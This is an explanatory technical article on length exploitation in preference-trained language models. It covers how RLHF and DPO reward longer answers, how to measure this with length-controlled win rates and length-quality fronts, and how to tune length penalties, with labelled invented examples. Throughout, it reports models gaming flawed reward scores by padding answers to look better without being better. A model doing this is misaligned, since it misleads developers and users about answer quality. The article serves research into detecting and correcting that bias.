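# Fixes for length exploitation in preference-trained language models, compared with simple length penalties and length normalization

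## Why training on preferences makes answers longer

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect judgements from people or other AI models about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. They then adjust the model until it tends to write the kind of answer judged better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As a side effect, models regularly write longer answers after this training, sometimes twice as long.

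Longer answers can be better, but length exploitation occurs when a model raises its score by writing longer answers that are not correspondingly better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed scores, places verbosity in the most common class of these exploits, in which models amplify surface traits that correlate with a high score but do not cause success at the task.

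### From preference pairs to a reward

Developers start with a model trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They first train it further on good example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then continue training one copy of the resulting model, called the policy π, and keep another copy frozen as the reference policy π_ref. The probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x is written π(y|x).

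In the second step, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, and an annotator picks the better answer (y_w) over the other (y_l) in each pair. The label records which answer won, but not why.

The third step turns these labels into a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score r(x,y). The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which takes the probability that one answer beats another to depend only on the gap between their scores:

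P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 2 means odds of about 88 to 12. Training lowers the loss

−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)),

averaged over all pairs, which shrinks as the winner's score rises above the loser's. Any feature that helps to tell winners from losers will lower this loss, whether or not the annotators cared about it.

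Last comes reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts probability towards the high scorers in small steps. The objective is the average reward minus a charge for drifting away from the reference policy:

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence here is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

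### The best policy, and a shortcut to it

This objective has an exact solution. Maximizing it is the same as minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, after dividing by −β. The reward can move inside the logarithm, which gives the average of log[π/(π_ref · exp(r/β))]. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, so divide it by its sum over all answers, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), and call the result π*. The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimum is therefore

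π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

In words, the best policy is the reference policy with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward over β.

That exponential can turn a slight bias toward length in the labels into a marked change in the model's behaviour. Suppose the reward model adds 0.2 to the score for every 100 extra tokens (the word pieces in which models read and write), regardless of content. If two answers are equally good but one is 100 tokens longer, the 0.2 gap raises the predicted preference for the longer one from 50% to only 55%. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the same gap multiplies the longer answer's weight relative to the shorter one by e², or about 7.4. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so this example illustrates the mechanism rather than predicting the size of the effect.

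Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to do away with the separate reward model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry loss needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term β log Z(x) drops out. Putting the trainable policy in place of π* leaves the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

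−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Developers can minimize this loss directly on the stored preference pairs, without a reinforcement learning loop. The policy's implicit reward for a response is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the reference policy's.

Z(x) cancels in the subtraction because it is the same for both answers. A reward for length remains because the answers differ in length, and the policy learns it. DPO therefore still has the length problem, even though it removes the separate reward model.

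### Longer answers win more often

Preference labels tend to favor longer answers. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The chosen answer was the longer one in 66% of the pairs in their test set. The share was 58% in the data that Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) took from Anthropic's set of helpful and harmless dialogues for *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*.

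A rule that ignores content can thus get many labels right. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the rule "the longer answer wins" on three data sets. It was correct on 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (long answers to general questions, with human labels), 59.6% in Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and 63.1% in RLCD (dialogues with machine-made preferences). Their trained reward models reached 61.5%, 70% and 80%. On each data set, the length rule achieved nearly half of the reward model's improvement over random guessing.

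Reward models learn to favor longer answers, so they rank test pairs less accurately when the chosen answer is the shorter one. The ordinary reward model of Chen and colleagues ranked 86.8% of pairs correctly when the chosen answer was longer, but only 39.3% when it was shorter, which is worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with two other base models, where accuracy fell from 80.7% to 56.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 80.9% to 47.6% for Gemma2-9B.

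The imbalance in the data is probably only part of the explanation. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs during training and found that the reward models gave the two answers in most pairs nearly equal scores. Most of the confident predictions favored the longer answer, including most of the confident mistakes. Length seems to be an easy pattern to learn in data that is otherwise difficult. After the researchers balanced the RLCD pairs by length, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

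Preference training also makes answers longer without a separate reward model. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on two data sets. The preferred answers were only slightly longer on average than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the Anthropic dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in summaries of Reddit posts. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Answers also grew longer as β fell, as expected from the exponential in the optimum, though a lower β also loosens every other restraint on the policy.

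Annotators may have good reason to favour length. Zhao and colleagues concede that people often want detail, that detail takes words, and that some prompts explicitly ask for a long answer. A reward with no correlation to length may therefore be the wrong target. This complicates every fix, because the part of the correlation that reflects quality is not labelled.

### How much of the improvement was length

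In 2023 Singhal and colleagues measured how much of PPO's reward gain comes from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B models on the three data sets and grouped the answers from before and after PPO into 20-token length buckets. Within a bucket, any gain in reward must come from something other than length. They averaged these within-bucket gains and divided the average by the total gain.

On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 in total but by only 0.02 between answers of equal length, so about 2% of the improvement was independent of length. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers had little room to grow because they were already close to the length limit before PPO. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because PPO made answers so much longer that few length buckets contained answers from both before and after training. In a run with three times the KL penalty, which kept the lengths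 closer together, the share was 15%.

Their second experiment was blunter. They threw the learned reward model away and ran PPO on a reward for length alone,

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|,

which peaks when the answer has the target length L (156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack, 120 for RLCD). A panel of simulated annotators, built on commercial language models, then compared the answers with those of the fine-tuned model from before PPO. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the panel picked the new answer.

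| Singhal and colleagues, 2023 | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Answer length after ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Answer length after PPO on length alone | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight samples without PPO | 48% | 57% | 52% |

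A reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from thousands of human or machine preferences. The last row suggests that this isn't only because the simulated annotators rate long answers higher. Taking the longest of eight samples from the untouched model produced longer answers on WebGPT than PPO on length alone (141 tokens against 118), but won less often. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only run lowered the win rate on RLCD from 64% to 51%, even though the answers grew to 163 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty blocks easy ways of lengthening answers, such as repetition, so that the policy has to add description instead.

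So the experiment may show that the learned rewards captured little besides length, or that the judges could not detect what else the rewards captured. Both explanations are probably partly right. These are also early results, from 7-billion-parameter models and reward models that would count as weak today, and the length-controlled win rate, which removes the estimated effect of length from a judge's verdicts, did not appear until 2024.

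### The bias in current reward models

Reward models have improved since then, but their scores still depend on length. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a correlation with length that is independent of content has persisted from the first language models trained with RLHF to today's. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (December 2025) reported a correlation of 0.533 between length and score for a standard Bradley–Terry reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.468 with their correction. The standard model's scores correlated with length even though the preferred texts in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). The 0.533 does not measure bias alone, because the longer answers may also have been better. But the training data's averages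 suggest that a developer cannot rule out length bias by checking that the preferred texts are no longer than the rejected ones.

The direction of the bias has become less predictable. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can be lengthened from about 170 words to nearly 480 and stay correct. An older model favoured the longer version. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the data against verbosity, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. A fix that pushes uniformly towards brevity could therefore make some reward models worse.

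Policies still produce longer answers after training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) includes a run with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against others for the same prompt. In that run, Qwen3-8B's average answer on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

### The fixes and the controls

Researchers have developed methods specifically to stop length exploitation. Park et al. add a term for the difference in length to the DPO loss. Chen et al. train a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and discard the length output before reinforcement learning begins. Zhao et al., Li et al. and Fein et al. each correct the reward model for length, either during or after training.

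There are also two simpler methods. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount α from the reward for every token or character in the answer. A length-normalized likelihood divides an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, so a preference loss compares averages instead of sums. Each method takes about one line of code and can serve as a control in an experiment. Beating an uncorrected reward model is weak evidence for a dedicated fix, because a simple length penalty might do the same. A stronger test is whether the fix improves on a simple control tuned with the same care.

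## How to measure whether a length fix helps

Researchers usually evaluate a chat model by its win rate against a fixed baseline, and the judge is now mostly another language model. This win rate cannot settle whether a length fix works, because the judge may favor long answers just as the reward model did. A fix that shortens answers would then lower the win rate even if the answers were no worse.

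Asking a model for more detailed or more concise answers can change its win rate substantially. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo answer the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a common benchmark, in three ways: normally, with a request for as much detail as possible, and with a request to be concise. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compared the detailed and concise answers with the normal ones. The detailed answers won 64.3% of the time and the concise ones 22.9%.

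Evidence on newer judges conflicts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, but warned against generalizing from one rubric and one way of measuring length differences. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested, even though their position bias had almost disappeared. The direction of verbosity bias may also depend on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested answers padded with filler and answers cut short. Claude slightly preferred the unpadded answers while some other judges preferred the padded ones, but all five judges could recognize the complete answer when the other was truncated. A study of length fixes therefore has to check its own judge for verbosity bias.

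### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues correct the judge's verdicts afterwards. They ask what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's, and they estimate it with a logistic regression. For instruction x, let z_m be the answer of the tested model m and z_b that of the baseline b. The predicted probability that the judge prefers z_m is

σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh( [len(z_m) − len(z_b)] / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

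The first term is the general difference in quality between the two models. The middle term is the length effect, where s is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ is how strongly the judge responds to length for this pair of models. The tanh makes each further increase in length matter less. The last term accounts for differences in how hard the instructions are (γ_x) and in how the models' performance varies with difficulty (ψ).

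The length-controlled win rate comes from the same fitted equation with the middle term set to zero:

100 · average over x of σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

The number is a prediction of what the judge would have said at equal length, made without rewriting any answers or asking the judge again. Suppose that φ is 1 and the other terms are zero. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's then has a 68% probability of winning, which rises to 72% at two standard deviations. After the correction, both probabilities are 50%.

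With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the three prompts ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, a much narrower spread than without it. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for that improvement is only suggestive (the bootstrap p-value was 0.07), and voters may like long answers too.

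A regression of this kind attributes to length anything that correlates with it. Dubois and colleagues exploited this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. Mild regularization of φ lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. Similarly, a length fix that made answers both shorter and worse on hard prompts could recover some of its lost win rate through the length correction.

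### How far to trust the corrected score

A model can still change its length-corrected score by writing more or less. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a Llama-3-8B model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), Hu, Song and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers in five length ranges and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

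| Average length (words) | 146 | 355 | 541 | 708 | 913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate (%) | 20.7 | 47.3 | 62.6 | 71.2 | 67.0 |
| Length-controlled win rate (%) | 43.8 | 47.4 | 51.0 | 54.3 | 36.2 |

The correction removes most of the slope up to about 700 words. At 913 words, the raw rate falls by four points and the corrected rate by eighteen, which looks more like an artifact of the equation than a large drop in quality. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a 146-word answer can leave out things the reader needed.

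Hu and colleagues also had 25 people who work with language models judge GPT-4's concise and detailed answers. The concise answers won 10.8% of the human comparisons, while their length-controlled win rate was 35.2%. The detailed answers won 61.6%, while their length-controlled rate was 54.1%. Hu and colleagues count these gaps as failures of the metric, which is only partly fair because the metric estimates preferences at equal length and the people compared answers of unequal length. The close match between the people and the uncorrected GPT-4 judge is more informative. Going from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate by 51 points with the human judges and by 50 with GPT-4. In this study, the length correction removed a preference for detail that the human readers shared.

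Fein and colleagues point out that the adjustment is learned from all the examples together, so it may also fit poorly where the effect of length varies by instruction, for example when some prompts call for longer answers than others.

Recent work suggests that length control is dependable only when the compared answers are similar in length. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) rechecked published AlpacaEval rankings with several judges and two forms of length control. One surprising result, a smaller Qwen model beating a larger one, held in every check. But the order of Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-235B under length control depended on the judge and the method. Claude's answers were about 43% shorter. A dedicated fix that cuts answers by 40% would create a similar gap with the uncorrected model, so length control may be unreliable for that comparison too.

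Other benchmarks now have similar corrections. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a new training method scored 20.40 on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard-v2, and 17.30 after applying the benchmark's length control to the same verdicts. Training on quality alone, with no length term, scored 16.60 under the same control. The 0.7-point lead is small enough that a different length adjustment might reverse it.

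### Length-quality fronts

Chen and colleagues avoided modelling the judge's bias at all. For *ODIN* they trained many policies with each method and looked at the best score each method reached at each length. GPT-4 compared every policy with the supervised model on 300 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, and they computed

win score = 50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / number of prompts.

They varied the learning rate, the KL penalty β and several other training settings. The PPO grid alone has 324 combinations, and they did not finish all of them. They aimed to score three checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) from each run, taking the one at step 500, the last one and the one with the highest reward. They plotted each checkpoint's win score against its average answer length, and the upper edge of a method's points is its length-quality front. If one front lies above another at 230 tokens,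 the first method produces better answers at that length. Because the average lengths are equal, a judge's preference for long answers favors neither method. By this test, their two-headed reward model beat the alternatives from 210 tokens upwards.

A front also shows whether a method improved the answers or only moved along the curve to a different length, which a single win rate does not show. For that reason, I would trust a front more than a regression if it didn't take so many resources and weren't so easily distorted by luck.

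The distortion comes from taking the maximum over several runs. With 300 prompts, half of them ties, a win score has a standard error of about 4 points. If a method's runs were all equally good and their errors independent, the best of 4 runs would score about 4 points too high on average, and the best of 16 about 7. The method with more runs would therefore get a higher front even if it were no better. Real errors are not fully independent, since all runs use the same prompts, but the bias still favors the method with more runs.

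### Comparing answers of equal length

A simpler check is to pick one checkpoint per method with roughly the same average length and compare them. Chen and colleagues did this for their human study in *ODIN*, at three lengths close to those of the supervised model (220 tokens), GPT-3.5 Turbo (238) and another preference-trained model (265). Eight students rated answers to 60 prompts at each length, with at least three ratings per answer.

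Two policies can have the same average length even when their answers to individual questions differ widely in length. One may write long answers to easy questions and short ones to hard questions, while the other does the reverse. Comparing only pairs of similar length solves this but discards data. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a way of building medical language models, includes a check restricted to pairs within about 20% of each other in length. Under one judge, the main model's win rate barely moved, from 58.8% to 56.9%. Under another, it fell from 52.8% to 48.1%, turning a narrow win into a narrow loss. One smaller model's win rate over its own starting point dropped from 75.3% to 59.5%. Four of the comparisons had only 6 to 50 matched pairs out of 516 questions, too few to support firm conclusions. The remaining questions may also be unusual, because they are the ones on which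 both models happened to write similar amounts.

Hu and colleagues keep all the questions and change the baseline instead. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length ranges, and they compare each tested answer with the reference from its own range. Human and GPT-4 win rates then agreed to within about a point. They also used the method to measure how much of DPO's benefit came from length. For the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, DPO added 4.7 points to the ordinary win rate but 3.2 to the length-matched one, so about a third of the gain disappeared. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the gain fell from 8.3 points to 7.0. The method's weak point is its references, because an answer written to fill 800 words may contain padding that makes it easy to beat.

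### Testing the reward model alone

Training a policy for every variant is slow, so researchers often test the reward model directly. The simplest test is to correlate its scores with answer length. The result depends heavily on whether they calculate the correlation over all answers together or among answers to the same prompt.

Only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt affect training. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves those differences unchanged, which is also why log Z(x) drops out of the DPO loss. But it can change the correlation between reward and length over all answers, so that correlation can be misleading. Fein and colleagues applied a correction that Huang and colleagues had proposed in 2025 to five reward models. The average absolute correlation over all answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average within prompts went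 from 0.10 to 0.12, and the within-prompt correlation was now negative in four of the five models. The correction would therefore not have helped with best-of-N, which samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward.

A second test is to split the preference pairs by whether the chosen or the rejected answer is longer and report accuracy on each group. A scorer that always picks the longer answer gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so its overall accuracy equals the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is longer. On the OpenAssistant test set that share is 66%, only about four points below the 70.1% that the ordinary reward model reached in *ODIN*, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of length bias.

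Splitting the test pairs by whether the chosen answer is longer or shorter exposes length bias. Zhao and colleagues argue that a good correction should lower accuracy on the half where the chosen answer is longer, because some of those correct choices came from favoring length. Equal accuracy on both halves is not enough, since random guessing would score 50% on each. The gap must shrink while accuracy on the half where the chosen answer is shorter rises enough to make up for most of the loss. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that tests on fixed data cannot certify a fix, so the policy's own answers need testing too.

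### Why zero correlation is the wrong target

Some questions need long answers, so the scores of a reward model that measured quality perfectly would correlate positively with length, and forcing that correlation to zero would make the scores less accurate.

Suppose a reward perfectly measures true quality, q, and q has correlation ρ with length. Subtracting the best linear prediction of q based on length gives a corrected reward that is uncorrelated with length and has a correlation of √(1 − ρ²) with q. That correlation is 0.95 if ρ is 0.3, and 0.80 if ρ is 0.6. Full correction therefore makes the reward less accurate when true quality is more strongly correlated with length.

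Hu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an answer's length from the effect of its content when GPT-4 is the judge. When they pasted GPT-4's answer three times over, the repeated version had a win rate below 50% against the single copy. Detailed answers with more information won more often than ordinary ones, and concise answers won less often. So, at least in these tests, GPT-4 judged largely by content, and length was a rough sign of how much content an answer had.

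A better target, proposed by Fein and colleagues, is that length should not affect the reward when correctness is held fixed. They can check this in school mathematics, since a solution stays correct when someone makes it wordier. Open-ended requests allow no such check, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* adds that the expected length is undefined for many of them. In practice, the best available evidence is a comparison at several lengths, with human readers for at least part of it.

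### What a fair simple control requires

All these measures compare one method with another, so the result depends on how well the other method was tuned. A length penalty has one setting, α, and its proper size depends on the scale of the reward. To remove the straight-line relation between reward and length, it would have to be

α = Cov(r, L) / Var(L) = ρ · (standard deviation of r) / (standard deviation of L),

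where L is the length and ρ is now the correlation between reward and length. Doubling every reward doubles the α needed. Reward models differ a great deal in scale: in the tests by Fein and colleagues, the average gap between chosen and rejected answers was 10.7 points for one model and 2.8 for another. A coefficient copied from one to the other could be several times too weak or too strong.

The formula gives only a starting value for α. It removes the whole correlation between reward and length, including the part that longer responses deserve, and the relation between the two shifts as the policy learns. Because of this shift, Chen and colleagues tuned α in *ODIN*, trying six values with one training algorithm and four with PPO. They lacked the computing power to run as many experiments with the penalty as without it, but they restricted the direct comparison to runs that shared the other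 training settings.

The invented figures below show what can go wrong when researchers test only one value of α. As before, the hypothetical reward model adds 0.2 for every 100 extra tokens, so an α of 0.002 cancels the bias.

| Invented example | Average length (tokens) | Win score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected reward | 300 | 57 |
| Penalty, α = 0.0005 | 280 | 57 |
| Penalty, α = 0.001 | 255 | 58 |
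| Penalty, α = 0.002 | 220 | 60 |
| Penalty, α = 0.004 | 150 | 51 |
| Dedicated fix | 220 | 60 |

A study that tested the penalty only at α = 0.0005 would report that the fix made answers 60 tokens shorter and 3 points better than the penalty did. Both results would be accurate, but the fix would still be no better than a penalty four times as strong. Testing only α = 0.004 would overstate the fix's advantage even more, by 9 points.

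Something like the first case may have happened when Zhao and colleagues compared their correction with a penalty at one fixed coefficient. With best-of-8 sampling on Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty shortened the selected answers only from 638 to 620 characters, while the correction shortened them to 543. The comparison lacks an obvious test, which is the same penalty with a larger coefficient.

A fair comparison with a length penalty tries values of α up to the point where answers are clearly too short, gives the penalty as many runs as the fix, and compares scores at equal length. Length-normalized likelihood needs equal tuning too. Dividing by the number of tokens makes the log-probabilities perhaps a hundred times smaller, so a β chosen for the sum will not suit the average. Tuning the baseline can change the result. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that sets β separately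 for each preference pair against ordinary DPO with a tuned β. The method had the higher length-controlled win rate on only two of the four models.

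## The per-token length penalty

The length penalty replaces the reward r(x,y) with

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) − α|y|,

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Everything else about training stays the same. A developer has only α to choose, but the right value depends on the strength of the KL penalty and on the scale of the reward, and researchers have chosen it in very different ways.

### What the penalty does to the best policy

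Putting r′ into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) · exp(−α|y|/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) again making the probabilities sum to one. Each extra token multiplies an answer's relative probability by exp(−α/β). Take two answers with the same reward and the same probability under the reference policy, one of them 100 tokens longer. If α is 0.001 and β is 0.1, the longer answer ends up 0.37 times as likely as the shorter one. If β is 0.01, the figure is 0.00005. The same α is a mild discouragement in the first case and close to a ban in the second.

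Only the ratios r/β and α/β appear in the formula, so multiplying r, α and β by the same number leaves the policy unchanged. Readers therefore need β and the spread of the rewards, as well as α, to judge how strong a penalty was. Best-of-N is an exception because it trains no policy. It doesn't use β, so α matters only relative to the reward.

A stronger KL penalty also shortens answers, but it does so less selectively. Suppose the reward is true quality q plus a bias of b per token. The exponent in the penalized optimum is then

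(q + (b − α)|y|) / β.

Raising β shrinks the whole expression, so the policy learns less about both quality and length, whereas raising α changes only the length term, and setting α equal to b removes it. Consistent with this, a larger β in the *ODIN* experiments prevented excessive growth in length but also held the policy closer to the supervised model and lowered its win score.

The formula also shows how fast answers shorten as α rises. Differentiating the average length under the optimal policy gives

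d(average length)/dα = −Var(|y|)/β,

where the variance is over the policy's own answers to one prompt. If those answers have a standard deviation of 80 tokens and β is 0.1, raising α by 0.0001 shortens the average answer by about 6 tokens. If the standard deviation is 10 tokens, the same increase shortens it by a tenth of a token. The penalty thus acts mainly on prompts where the policy could plausibly write a little or a lot.

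### Too weak and too strong

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus 0.01 for every token, and a prompt has three candidate answers.

| Invented example | Tokens | Quality | Reward without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| B | 300 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| C | 400 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

C is the best answer, and its extra length is useful. B is padded. It is twice as long as A and worse, but gets a higher reward. With a penalty of α per token, the rewards become 2.7 − 150α for A, 3.6 − 300α for B and 6.5 − 400α for C. A overtakes B once α exceeds 0.006 (150α > 0.9), and C stays ahead of A only while α is below 0.0152 (250α < 3.8).

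| α | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 6.5 | C, B, A |
| 0.004 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 | C, B, A |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 | C, A, B |
| 0.02 | −0.3 | −2.4 | −1.5 | A, C, B |
| 0.03 | −1.8 | −5.4 | −5.5 | A, B, C |

If the penalty is too weak, the padded answer still scores higher than the concise one, but if it is too strong, the best answer no longer wins. With a penalty of 0.03, the best answer scores lower than even the padded one.

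C ranks first even without a penalty, so best-of-3 would not reveal the bias here. The bias would affect a method that trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair, because it would use A as the bad answer when B is worse.

The acceptable range for α is wide in this example because the answers differ a lot in quality. The closer they are in quality, the more exactly α has to match the bias b. The limits depend on the quality gap between two answers divided by the number of extra tokens in the longer one. When the shorter answer is better, α has to be greater than b minus this ratio, which is 0.01 − 0.6/150 = 0.006 for A and B. When the longer answer is better, α has to be less than b plus this ratio, which is 0.01 + 1.3/250 = 0.0152 for A and C. If C had a quality of only 1.3, this upper limit would fall to 0.0104.

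When β is small, the policy changes abruptly as α crosses the edge of the range. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.014, C scores 0.3 higher than A, and training makes C about 20 times as likely relative to A as it was under the reference policy. With α at 0.016, C scores 0.2 lower than A, and training makes it about one-seventh as likely relative to A as it was under the reference policy.

In reasoning tasks, the reward is accuracy and has no length bias. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) shows that for these tasks, a reward with a fixed penalty per token is highest at the length where another token adds as much accuracy as the penalty subtracts. Any positive penalty therefore stops the model short of its highest accuracy. When the reward is biased, the best length is instead where another token adds α − b to quality, because the part of the penalty up to b offsets the bias and only the excess lowers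 quality.

### How researchers have set α

Singhal and colleagues tied the penalty to the spread of the rewards. In their PPO runs they used

R′ = R + (1 − |y|/N) · σ,

where σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of the rewards in a batch. They set N to roughly the average answer length before PPO: 100 tokens for WebGPT, 200 for Stack and 50 for RLCD. The term looks like a target length, with a bonus below N and a charge above it. But every answer in the batch gets the same +σ, which does not affect the optimal policy. What remains is an ordinary penalty with α = σ/N, or 0.01σ per token on WebGPT, 0.005σ on Stack and 0.02σ on RLCD.

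Unlike a fixed penalty, this rule adapts to the scale of the reward, but it ignores how strongly the reward depends on length. Two reward models with equally spread scores get the same penalty, even if one model's scores don't depend on length. The starting value from the previous section accounts for this dependence by multiplying the ratio of the reward's standard deviation to that of length by their correlation, ρ. On WebGPT, ρ was 0.72 among answers to the same prompt, so the two rules agree there only if answer lengths have a standard deviation of about 72 tokens.

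In *ODIN*, Chen and colleagues replaced the scaled term with the tuned constant α described earlier. A constant does not follow the changing relation between reward and length either, but tuning can find a value that works reasonably well over a whole run. They tried four values for PPO (0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001 per token) and six for ReMax, a simpler algorithm, ranging from 0.000001 to 0.001.

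Those ranges look sensible given β, because the search ran from almost no penalty to an overwhelming one. The ReMax experiments used β values from 0.001 to 0.01. At 0.005, the weakest of the six penalties multiplies the relative probability of an answer with 100 extra tokens by 0.98, and the strongest multiplies it by about two billionths. The penalty raised the length-quality front with both algorithms, but by less than the two-headed reward model did.

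A third approach is to use a fixed penalty without searching for the best value. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) noticed that their Llama-3-8B policy wrote much longer answers after training and subtracted 0.001 from the reward for every character. English text has roughly four characters per token, so this is about 0.004 per token, four times the largest value in *ODIN*. The two reward models have different scales, so these numbers alone do not show which penalty was stronger.

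Dong and colleagues used the penalized reward only to choose preference pairs for DPO. They sampled several answers to each prompt, ranked them by penalized reward, and paired the best with the worst, so α affects the policy only by changing which answers make up the pair. DPO uses the label for which answer is preferred but not the size of the difference in penalized reward, so the factor exp(−α/β) does not apply.

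| Dong and colleagues, 2024 | No penalty | 0.001 per character |
|---|---|---|
| Average length on Arena-Hard | 656 | 382 |
| Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval | 31.3 | 38.1 |
| Score on Arena-Hard, no length control | 29.1 | 22.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.7 | 78.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 64.6 | 66.5 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 62.2 | 60.4 |

With the penalty, answers became 42% shorter, while the score on AlpacaEval rose by about 7 points and the score on Arena-Hard fell by 7. Dong and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard rewards verbosity and needed a length correction. They point out that a policy trained with another reward model wrote the longest answers (745) and beat the penalized policy on Arena-Hard, but did far worse on AlpacaEval. However, AlpacaEval's length-controlled score is also least reliable when the compared policies differ this much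 in length. A weaker penalty might have kept most of the gain on AlpacaEval with a smaller loss on Arena-Hard, but Dong and colleagues tested only one value.

### Copying a coefficient

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) later used the same penalty of 0.001 per character as a baseline for its own correction, which estimates a curve of reward against length. It applied the penalty unchanged to 33 reward models, so the results show how a fixed coefficient performs across different reward scales.

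The penalty was a good baseline on average. It noticeably raised accuracy on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs for testing reward models. But the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.29 to 0.21. For some models with a strong preference for long answers, the penalty changed no rankings. Others ended up preferring short answers.

A second test used eight reward models to rank 184 language models by their AlpacaEval answers. The penalty brought most of the rankings closer to those from human votes and from GPT-4, but it made internlm2-7b-reward worse and had no effect on Eurus-RM-7b. Huang and colleagues also tried it on the implicit rewards of DPO-trained models, where it usually had no effect because the rewards were so large. If two answers differ by 600 characters, the penalty changes the gap between their rewards by 0.6, which is trivial when the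 gap is 20.

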